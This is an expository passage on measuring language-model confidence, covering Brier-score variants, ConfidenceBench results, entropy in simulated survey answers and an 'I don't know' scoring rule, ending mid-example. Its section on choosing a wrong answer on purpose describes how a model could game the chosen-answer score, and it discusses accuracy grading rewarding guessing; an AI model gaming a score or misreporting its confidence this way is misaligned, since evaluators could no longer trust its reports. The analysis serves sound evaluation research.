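A single estimate is very rough, but the average over many questions is unbiased. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 and the first option is correct, so the true score is 0.12. Two answers are both wrong and different 6% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1, and both wrong and the same 3% of the time, which gives an estimate of 2. The estimate is otherwise 0, so its average is 0.06 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.12. On 2,364 questions like this one, the standard error would be about 0.008. With ten answers, averaging the estimate over all 45 pairs gives exactly the corrected score above.

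Shao and colleagues reverse the scale so that higher is better, and apply the estimator to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. Their measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the four results, multiplied by 100. To check it, they computed BrierLM and the log score for ordinary language models during training. The rank correlation was −0.991, so the models and checkpoints were in almost the same order on both measures.

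Both the correction and the two-answer estimator require independent answers. Shuffling the options at random before each answer, as in the medical experiment, keeps the answers independent. The result then describes the model's average behaviour over all orders of the options, at the temperature the evaluator chose. Neither method can fix the published medical Brier scores, because those depend on entropy and on the most frequent answer. Anyone with the saved answers could instead compute the corrected full Brier score for each version of each question.

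## Stated confidence in ConfidenceBench: the Brier score of the chosen answer

Asking a model to state its confidence is easy, but developers seldom publish how well calibrated that confidence is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Scale AI collects models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and publishes a calibration error, but its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

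ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Confidence Bench* (2026), ranks models by the Brier score of their stated confidence. The benchmark appeared in July 2026 and has 200 four-option questions, which its creators keep private so that developers cannot train on them. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
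- High-precision mathematics, where a small rounding error leads to one of the wrong options.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Models are prompted for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that the answer is correct. The prompt describes 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times at a temperature of 1. One human volunteer answered the same questions once, with internet access and one minute per question.

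### The results

The Brier score in this table is the chosen-answer version.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
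| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.143 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 0.182 if each had stated a constant confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Gemini's score therefore came more from accuracy, and Claude's more from informative confidence. The volunteer's confidence was more informative than either model's, since a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208.

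The volunteer finished only 0.002 behind the two models, whose scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012, so the order of the top three means little. The human accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, these average 66%, but the reported average is 70.5%.

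Still, models have probably caught up with people on this kind of test. On an earlier version, shown on the website *Confidence Bench*, a human scored 397 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. That version had 100 questions and used a different scoring formula.

The three GPT-5 rows come from one model with different amounts of reasoning. Low effort gave the worst score, but high effort was no better than standard. Slightly lower accuracy at low effort accounts for about 0.009 of the 0.024 difference in score between low and standard effort. Run-to-run standard deviations were up to 0.016, so these results are only weak evidence that more reasoning improves stated confidence.

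Some models refused to answer, mostly on word-lookup questions, where they declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. According to the paper, a refusal counts as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse difficult questions. However, the published accuracies seem to leave refusals out. An average over three runs of 200 questions must be a multiple of 1/600. The accuracies of all eight models that never refused fit this, but those of five of the seven that sometimes refused do not. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy of 72.1%, for example, falls between 432/600 and 433/600, but it matches 380 right answers out of the 527 questions that the model answered.

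The omission matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 18.7% of the time. If its Brier score also leaves out refusals, applying the stated rule would raise the score from 0.133 to about 0.143 and lower the model's accuracy from 70.5% to about 62%. The top of the ranking would stay the same.

### Newer models on other tasks

ConfidenceBench does not cover the current generation of models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which a results table in There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* dates to April 2026. The same table dates Gemini 3.1 Pro to February 2026. GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Studies of later models use different tasks, so their results cannot be compared with the ConfidenceBench scores.

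In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on this task, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was extremely overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its probabilities were much too high, but they ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714.

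A good result on one test of stated confidence is weak evidence of a good result on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on ConfidenceBench, but when it read values from charts in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), its average confidence was 97.8% and its accuracy was 84.3%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell an author's age, and Gemini's confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong than when it was right.

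### Correct guesses that worsen the score

According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence on unknowable questions but were right much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy supports this, since it implies that the model got at least 30.7% of the unknowable questions right, even if it answered all the others correctly.

Some of these questions may therefore be partly guessable. General knowledge might make one colour of kiosk more likely than the others, or some letters might be correct more often than others. The prompt may also have encouraged models to state exactly 25%, since it gives that number for a random guess. Stated confidence is coarse in any case. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different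 values on one test and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

The chosen-answer Brier score treats these lucky or well-informed guesses strangely. If a model always states 25% and a fraction a of its answers are right, its average score is

a × 0.75² + (1 − a) × 0.25² = 0.0625 + a/2

At an accuracy of 25% the score is 0.1875. At 40% it is 0.2625, which is worse, although the model got more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions and scored worse than 0.1875 on them, as this formula would predict.

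Unknowable questions also limit how well any model can score. A model that answered every question in the other three categories correctly with full confidence, and whose stated confidence in this category matched its chance of guessing right, would have an overall score of 0.047, almost half the winning score of 0.103.

### Why a calibrated model can score worse than a guesser

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25%. Five of the 15 models scored worse, and the paper presents this as a failure of calibration.

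A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate as the guesser, but its score is worse, at 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25. A calibrated model with a constant confidence c scores c(1 − c), which is worse than the guesser's 0.1875 whenever c is between 25% and 75%. The guesser scores better because it is wrong so often, and a wrong answer with low confidence adds little to the score.

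A Brier score above the baseline therefore does not by itself show poor calibration. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, above the baseline, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.149, well below it, but Opus 4.1 had the lower ECE.

Each model's constant-confidence score is a better comparison than the baseline. Of the five models above the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat their constant-confidence scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly equalled its own. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly worse, at 0.251 against 0.244. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far worse, at 0.367 against 0.247, so its stated confidence was harmful.

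### Choosing a wrong answer on purpose

A second fault of the chosen-answer score is that the model decides which answer its confidence refers to. A model that knows the correct option can choose a different one, state 0% and get a perfect score of 0. A model that is less certain can also improve its score this way. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 90% and each of the others 3.3%, and these probabilities are right. If it honestly chooses the likely option and states 90%, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but if it chooses an unlikely option and states 3.3%, its expected score is 0.03, which is better.

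The ConfidenceBench models show no sign of doing this. All of them were right more than half the time, and the prompt does not include the scoring rule. The problem would become serious if a developer used this score alone to train a model, or to choose between models without looking at accuracy.

The Brier score over all four options removes both faults. The table gives expected scores for models whose probabilities are right.

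| Behaviour | Chosen-answer Brier score | Full Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with 25% on every option | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Puts 50% on its answer and 16.7% on each other option | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Puts 90% on its answer and 3.3% on each other option | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Has the same probabilities but chooses a 3.3% option | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The model that is right half the time gets a better full score than the guesser. Choosing an unlikely option does not improve the full score, because it depends on all four probabilities and not on which answer the model chooses. The model could appear less informed only by reporting false probabilities, which have a worse expected score.

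### Estimating the full score from published results

ConfidenceBench did not collect probabilities for the other three options, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that a model with confidence c would have divided the remaining probability evenly among the others. Its full Brier score is then (4/3)(1 − c)² for a right answer and (4/3)c² + 2/3 for a wrong one. Averaged over the test, this gives

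full Brier score ≈ 4/3 × chosen-answer Brier score + 2/3 × error rate

The table shows this formula's values for the top three results and the five models above the baseline. The last column is the Brier skill score, which is 0 for equal probabilities.

| | Chosen-answer Brier score | Estimated full Brier score | Estimated skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
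| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.79 | −0.05 |

Under the full score, four of the five models that appeared to do worse than guessing do clearly better than guessing. The tie for first place also disappears, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher accuracy improves its full score. The exact values depend on the assumption that a model splits its remaining probability evenly among the wrong options. If it instead put all of it on one wrong option, its full score on a right answer would be 1.5 times the estimate.

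### Asking for all four probabilities

To measure the full Brier score directly, an evaluator would have to ask for a percentage probability for each of the four options and tell the model to make them add up to 100. The evaluator would also need a rule for replies that don't add up to 100 and a rule for ties, because the model's answer would be the option with the highest probability. With all four probabilities, the evaluator could calculate normalised entropy too.

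Asking for a full distribution can itself improve the stated confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared several prompts on three multiple-choice tests. GPT-4.1's chosen-answer Brier score was 0.263 when it stated a single confidence and 0.163 when it stated a full distribution, with almost the same accuracy. Without the instruction to make the probabilities sum to one, the score rose to 0.236, but rescaling the probabilities afterwards brought it down to 0.159. A program can therefore correct most sets of probabilities that don't sum to one. Wang and colleagues scored only the chosen answer, so their results don't measure how good the other probabilities were.

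Asking for a full distribution takes more tokens and works better on some questions than others. On olympiad mathematics problems without listed options, it lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step calculation leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to consider. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites results for GPT-4 in which asking for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, lowered ECE on two sets of questions and raised it on a third.

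### Training with a Brier term or with entropy targets

Developers who train a model to state its confidence have to deal with deliberate wrong answers, because training rewards any trick that raises the score. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for correctness. In general form, with y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = λy − (c − y)²

where λ is the weight on correctness. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the average reward is λp − p(1 − p).

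With λ = 0, only the Brier term remains, as in ConfidenceBench. An answer that has probability p = 0.9 of being correct, and is given with that confidence, then scores −0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. With λ = 0.5, the deliberately wrong answer still scores higher whenever p is below 0.5. Damani and colleagues use λ = 1, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always scores higher on average when its confidence is honest. Their proof implies that this is the smallest λ that works for every p.

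In their HotpotQA experiment, the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The combined reward lowered ECE more than this analysis did. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, adding the analysis lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. With the combined reward, ECE was 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

Even after this training, when the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the stated confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1 on tests outside the training data. In a follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give several answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must sum to at most 1. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, a set of three answers contained the correct one 27% of the time,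 compared with 22% for three separate replies from a model trained to give single answers. On medical diagnosis, however, the first answer's accuracy was 43%, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

Entropy can also provide a training target. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, March 2026) compares this approach with a Brier reward. It uses open questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which have no listed options, so its entropy is not the normalised entropy of an answer distribution. The method has three steps.

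1. The model answers each training question several times. A program represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and computes an entropy that is low when the answers have similar meanings.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on questions with known answers, converts this entropy into a probability that the model's answer is wrong.
3. The model sees the question and its own earlier answer, and states how likely the answer is to be wrong. Its reward is higher the closer it comes to the probability from step 2.

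The Brier reward instead compared the stated probability with whether the answer was wrong. It needed no correctness term because the answers were already fixed, so the model could not raise its reward by choosing a wrong one.

| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, open questions | AUROC, open questions | ECE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, with written reasoning | 34.2% | 66.2% | 22.3% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 83.4% | 33.3% |
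| Entropy targets | 7.2% | 81.5% | 3.2% |

Entropy targets gave much better calibration on the open questions, while the Brier reward was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Noise in the right-or-wrong labels is one likely reason for the calibration gap. The Brier reward counts an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong as either right or wrong, but the answer's entropy target can be close to 0.30. The noise should average out with enough training because the Brier score is proper, but these models had only 1,000 training updates.

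The comparison also favoured the entropy method because its targets had already gone through Platt scaling. Applying the same correction to the Brier-trained model's confidences might have removed much of the difference on questions similar to those in training. The correction would be less certain to help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither model saw in this training. On GSM8K, the Brier-trained model was worse calibrated than the model with no extra training. This result is stronger evidence for entropy targets, but it comes from one small model and one test.

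## Survey questions with no correct answer: what normalised entropy shows

The Brier score requires a correct option, which survey questions usually lack. "What is this person's sex?" and "How worried are you about crime?" have different answers for different people. An evaluator can still compute normalised entropy, which doesn't require a correct option, and compare it with the entropy of people's answers.

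Some researchers make such comparisons to learn whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Others hope to replace some human respondents with simulated ones.

### Twenty-five census questions

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. The researchers computed normalised entropy from the probabilities of the option letters and compared the models' responses with the 2019 answers of about 3.2 million people.

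The entropy of people's answers varied greatly from question to question. It was close to 1 for sex, which splits the population almost evenly, and much lower for whether the person had given birth in the past year, because most people answered no. The entropy of the base models' answers depended on the model and tended to rise with model size, but it hardly depended on the question.

A preference for the letter A explained much of this pattern. The researchers presented the options in different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that every answer was labelled A equally often. They then calculated

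A-bias = average probability of the letter A − 1/K

A-bias is 0 for a model that ignores the labels. For a model that always picks A, it is 0.5 with two options and 0.75 with four. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often put nearly all their probability on A. Chat models had about as much A-bias as base models.

Option A always came first in this test, so an apparent bias toward A might have been a bias toward the first position. The researchers separated the two in five families of open models by also shuffling the letters. They found both biases, but the letter bias was more widespread and shrank less as models got larger. When they replaced the label B with I, the bias in small models shifted from A to I, which supports their guess that models favour letters that often begin English sentences as whole words. Labels such as R, S and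 N reduced the letter bias somewhat, but the bias toward certain positions grew.

### Entropy before and after averaging over orders

To remove these effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each answer's probability over the different option orders. Base models of every size then had a normalised entropy close to 1 on almost every question.

A normalised entropy of 1 after averaging over option orders can come from two different kinds of model. Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, and a model always picks whichever is labelled A. It gives X a probability of 1 when X is labelled A, and 0 when X is labelled B. Its normalised entropy is 0 in each order, but its average distribution is (0.5, 0.5), which has a normalised entropy of 1. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 in both orders has the same average distribution.

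The average of the entropies in the separate orders distinguishes these models. The table compares it with the entropy of the average distribution.

| Model | Probability of X when labelled A, then B | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00, 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leans towards A | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.28 |
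| Prefers X | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Prefers X and leans towards A | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The difference is the mutual information between the order and the answer, which measures how much knowing the order helps to predict the answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the order does not affect the model's probabilities.

For the census questions, the results before and after averaging allow a rough version of this comparison. Small base models had low entropy in the original order and high entropy after averaging, so their probabilities depended mostly on the labels. Many of the larger ones already had entropy close to 1 in the original order, so their probabilities were nearly equal even without averaging.

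Averaging probabilities over the option orders can also hide a preference among the answers, so a near-uniform average does not prove that a model has none. Suppose a model's logit for X is 1 higher than for Y, which would give X a probability of 0.73, but the label A adds 4 to the logit of whichever option has it. X then gets 0.993 when it is labelled A and 0.047 when it is labelled B. The average is 0.52, which looks like indifference. Averaging the logit differences, 5 and −3, instead gives 1, which recovers the 0.73. This works only if the label adds the same amount in every order.

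### Which groups a model seems to represent

An earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of demographic groups. Base models' answers appeared to match those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics best, and those of people over 65 and widowed people poorly. One possible explanation is that the training text represented some groups better than others.

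Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a simpler explanation for why some groups appear well represented. Among the income, political and religious groups, the apparently well-represented groups were those whose answers came closest to an even split. Among the age and marital-status groups, people over 65 and the widowed were furthest from an even split. A model that gives the options nearly equal probabilities will resemble any evenly divided group, whatever its members believe. If one group answers yes 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that gives yes a probability of 50% is equally close to both, although their majorities disagree.

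The same relationship appeared in the census data and in two international surveys with about 2,300 questions. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made entropy vary more between questions but did not consistently bring the answers closer to people's. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census, but they were closer to the census than to equal probabilities on only six of the 25 questions.

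Santurkar and colleagues also reported that post-training with human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Three large chat models departed from the general pattern before results were averaged over the orders of the answer options, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that label and order effects could have caused the reported shift.

The paper gives the KL divergence of the census answers from equal probabilities as K × (1 − normalised entropy), but the factor should be ln K, as in the identity given earlier. For two options, the factor is then about 0.69 instead of 2. The error should not affect the results, because the researchers define the divergences they report directly from the probabilities.

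These findings do not rule out that a model represents some groups better than others. They mean that a claim of this kind has to show more than closeness to a group, because equal probabilities can achieve that. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this comparison into their score. They measured the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and calculated

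score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal probabilities' distance from people)

Like the Brier skill score, this score is 0 for equal probabilities. They averaged the denominator over each dataset to keep the score stable. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human opinions, choices and judgements. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 59% of that from equal probabilities. Ten models scored below zero.

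Hu and colleagues also grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 tuning began to lower the score. They attribute this to the lower entropy of instruction-tuned models. However, the base models' advantage on divided questions may reflect little skill, since a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options on every question will be nearly right when people are evenly divided. The comparison also mixed two methods, because the researchers read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to write down percentages.

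### Fifty answers to the same question

The census study found entropy close to the maximum in base models, but a July 2026 study found almost none in a chat model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o personas, which were short descriptions of imaginary respondents stating their race, sex, age, education, income and party. They paired each of 20 opinion questions, all with five-point scales, with five personas. GPT-4o answered each of the 100 pairs 50 times at a temperature of 1.

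In 57 combinations, all 50 answers were identical, and in 80, one answer appeared more than 90% of the time. Mean entropy was 0.145 nats, or 9% of the maximum. Estimating entropy from counts of 50 answers across five options biases it downward by at most about 0.04 nats, so the mean would still be low after correction.

The two studies measured different things.

| | Census study, base models | Sampling study |
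|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | A persona and the question |
| Source of the distribution | Letter probabilities | 50 sampled answers |
| Option order | Averaged over many orders | Fixed |
| Normalised entropy | Close to 1 | 0.09 |

The gap arises partly because post-training makes models concentrate their probability, and partly because the order of the options was fixed. The fixed order yields an average of entropies, whereas the census study averaged the probabilities first and then calculated the entropy.

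Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt from call to call. The mean entropy for a persona and question rose from 0.145 to 0.562 nats, which is 35% of the maximum. If answers to each fixed prompt varied about as much as before, roughly three-quarters of the 0.562 nats came from differences between prompts. Changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words added only 0.003 nats.

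The extra variety made the simulated survey more accurate, so the sensitivity to the prompt that distorted the census answers was useful here. With one answer from each of 100 personas on 100 questions, the total variation distance from the real poll results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any spread would help when answers are so concentrated, but the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real differences, and the correlation between the two across questions rose from 0.57 to 0.68.

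### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

GPT-4o came much closer to the poll results when Jang and colleagues asked it once, without personas, to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. The distance from the poll results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they sampled answers using personas. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question did not bring the sampled answers closer to the poll results. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the sampled answers.

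A simpler test had the same outcome. Told to pick A with 70% probability and B with 30%, GPT-4o picked A in all 200 calls. With the percentages reversed, it always picked B. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, which is easy because the prompt contains the numbers. The poll test is better evidence of knowledge about people, though GPT-4o may have seen some of the published poll results in training.

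Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. In tests of five models on five target distributions, the distance between the sampled answers and the target exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations. When the same models listed 20 draws in a single reply, the distance never exceeded 0.05.

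*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a large US election survey. Asking for the distribution directly gave results closer to people's answers than simulating individuals did in 1,299 of 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group. The simulated individuals' answers also varied far too little.

The entropy of repeated answers measures how consistently the model replies to a prompt, while the entropy of a stated distribution reflects the model's estimate of how much people disagree. Low entropy over repeated answers therefore does not show that the model predicts agreement among people.

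### Comparing the spread of people's and models' answers

Low entropy for a single persona is not necessarily a mistake. A real person asked the same question 50 times might also give the same answer almost every time. Unlike the entropy of a population's answers, the entropy of one persona's repeated answers doesn't include differences between people. But six attributes describe many different people, so a persona built from them should leave some doubt about the answer.

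The same distinction matters in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday inferences. The researchers made two pairs of statements from each of 105 questions in COPA, an existing test of everyday reasoning, giving 210 pairs. They illustrate this kind of pair with "There was an accident on the highway" and "Traffic was worse than usual". For each pair, between 25 and 30 people rated how likely the second statement was, given the first, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each pair 30 times.

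The models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every pair. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, and matched people worst on the pairs that people disagreed about. Raising the temperature did not help, because the models often began to produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Giving a model a different persona for each rating was also not enough. Even the combined ratings of all eight models, which include differences between respondents, matched people's ratings less closely than a second group of people's ratings did.

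Kamath and colleagues used differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous scales. It can be negative and has no fixed maximum, so their values are not comparable with normalised entropy values.

Entropy detects some failures that other measures of spread miss. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B fill in a six-item personality questionnaire with five answer categories. Without a persona, the model put 60% of its answers in the middle category and the rest at the two extremes, never using the second or fourth. The extreme answers made the variance similar to that of real people, but normalised entropy was 0.53 for the model and 0.95 for people. The model's normalised entropy rose to 0.87 when each prompt included a real person's answers to a different questionnaire.

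*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy ignores where answers lie on an ordered scale. If half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, the normalised entropy on a five-point scale is 0.43. It is also 0.43 if half agrees and half strongly agrees, although the second group's members' opinions are much closer together.

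### Scoring against each person's own answer

A survey question does have a correct answer if the task is to predict what a particular person said. This allowed Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) to apply a proper score to survey predictions in *Probable but Not Valid*. They gave models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and compared the models' predictions with the employees' real answers to 68 questions about work.

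They used the ranked probability score, a variant of the Brier score for ordered scales. It adds up the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so if a person strongly agreed, a prediction of "agree" is penalised less than one of "strongly disagree". The reference forecast did not use the profile and was the same for every person: the answer frequencies of 163 other employees.

The researchers tested 14 "decision models", which returned a probability for every point on the scale. They also tested 31 ordinary language models, asking each question 20 times for up to 30 of the employees and counting the answers.

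| Forecast | Median entropy (nats) | Error compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Other employees' answer frequencies | 1.36 | Reference |
| Decision models' probabilities | 1.37 | 6–55% higher, median 20% |
| Language models' repeated answers | 0.32 | 41–104% higher, median 57% |
| Equal probabilities | Maximum | 42% higher |

The profiles gave little help in predicting individual answers, since a statistical model fitted to the other employees' profiles and answers beat the reference by only 1.0%. For all 31 language models, the pooled answers for all employees predicted each person better than the answers for that person alone. The language models' repeated answers therefore had lower entropy than the profiles justified.

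The decision models had almost exactly the right entropy, but all fourteen did worse than the reference. Most of their error came from the difference between their average probabilities and the real frequencies of the answers.

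## Adding an "I don't know" option: the Distributional Correctness Score

Most multiple-choice tests have no "I don't know" option. An evaluator who adds one must decide how to score the probability that a model puts on it, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading encourages models to make things up. When accuracy is the score, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit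 for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
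| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% of its answers correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

The researchers propose telling the model in the prompt how wrong answers will be penalised. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 version misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. Plaut and colleagues applied the same rule from outside the model, but here the model itself has to judge whether its probability of being right exceeds t, and answer only if it does. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But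 with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know".

The argument is about accuracy and does not carry over to the Brier score, which already favours equal probabilities over a confident guess.

### The formula and its threshold

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty on the final reply still ignores how a model spreads its doubt. A model can hedge towards wrong options or towards "I don't know", and Burns considers the first more dangerous. The proposed Distributional Correctness Score, or DCS, adds "I don't know" to the options and uses all the probabilities:

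DCS = (r × p(correct) − w × p(wrong)) × (1 − p(don't know))

Here p(wrong) is the total probability of all the wrong options, and r and w are weights that the evaluator chooses. With the default weights of 1, the score runs from −1, when all the probability is on wrong options, to 1, when it is all on the correct option. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0.

With the default weights, moving probability from wrong options to "I don't know" always raises the score. A model that puts 40% of its probability on the correct option scores −0.20 if the other 60% is on wrong options, and 0.16 if that 60% is on "I don't know".

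The weights set a threshold for guessing. A fully confident answer has a positive expected score only if its probability of being right exceeds

w / (r + w)

The threshold is one half by default. Setting r = 1 and w = 3, the same ratio of reward to penalty as in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, raises it to 0.75, and the score then runs from −3 to 1. Burns's formal definition requires r to be at least as large as w, which would rule out any threshold above one half. The paper's examples use thresholds up to 0.9, so this requirement is probably a mistake.

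### Two models with 40% on the correct option

Burns illustrates the score with two models that answer the same question, where C is correct.

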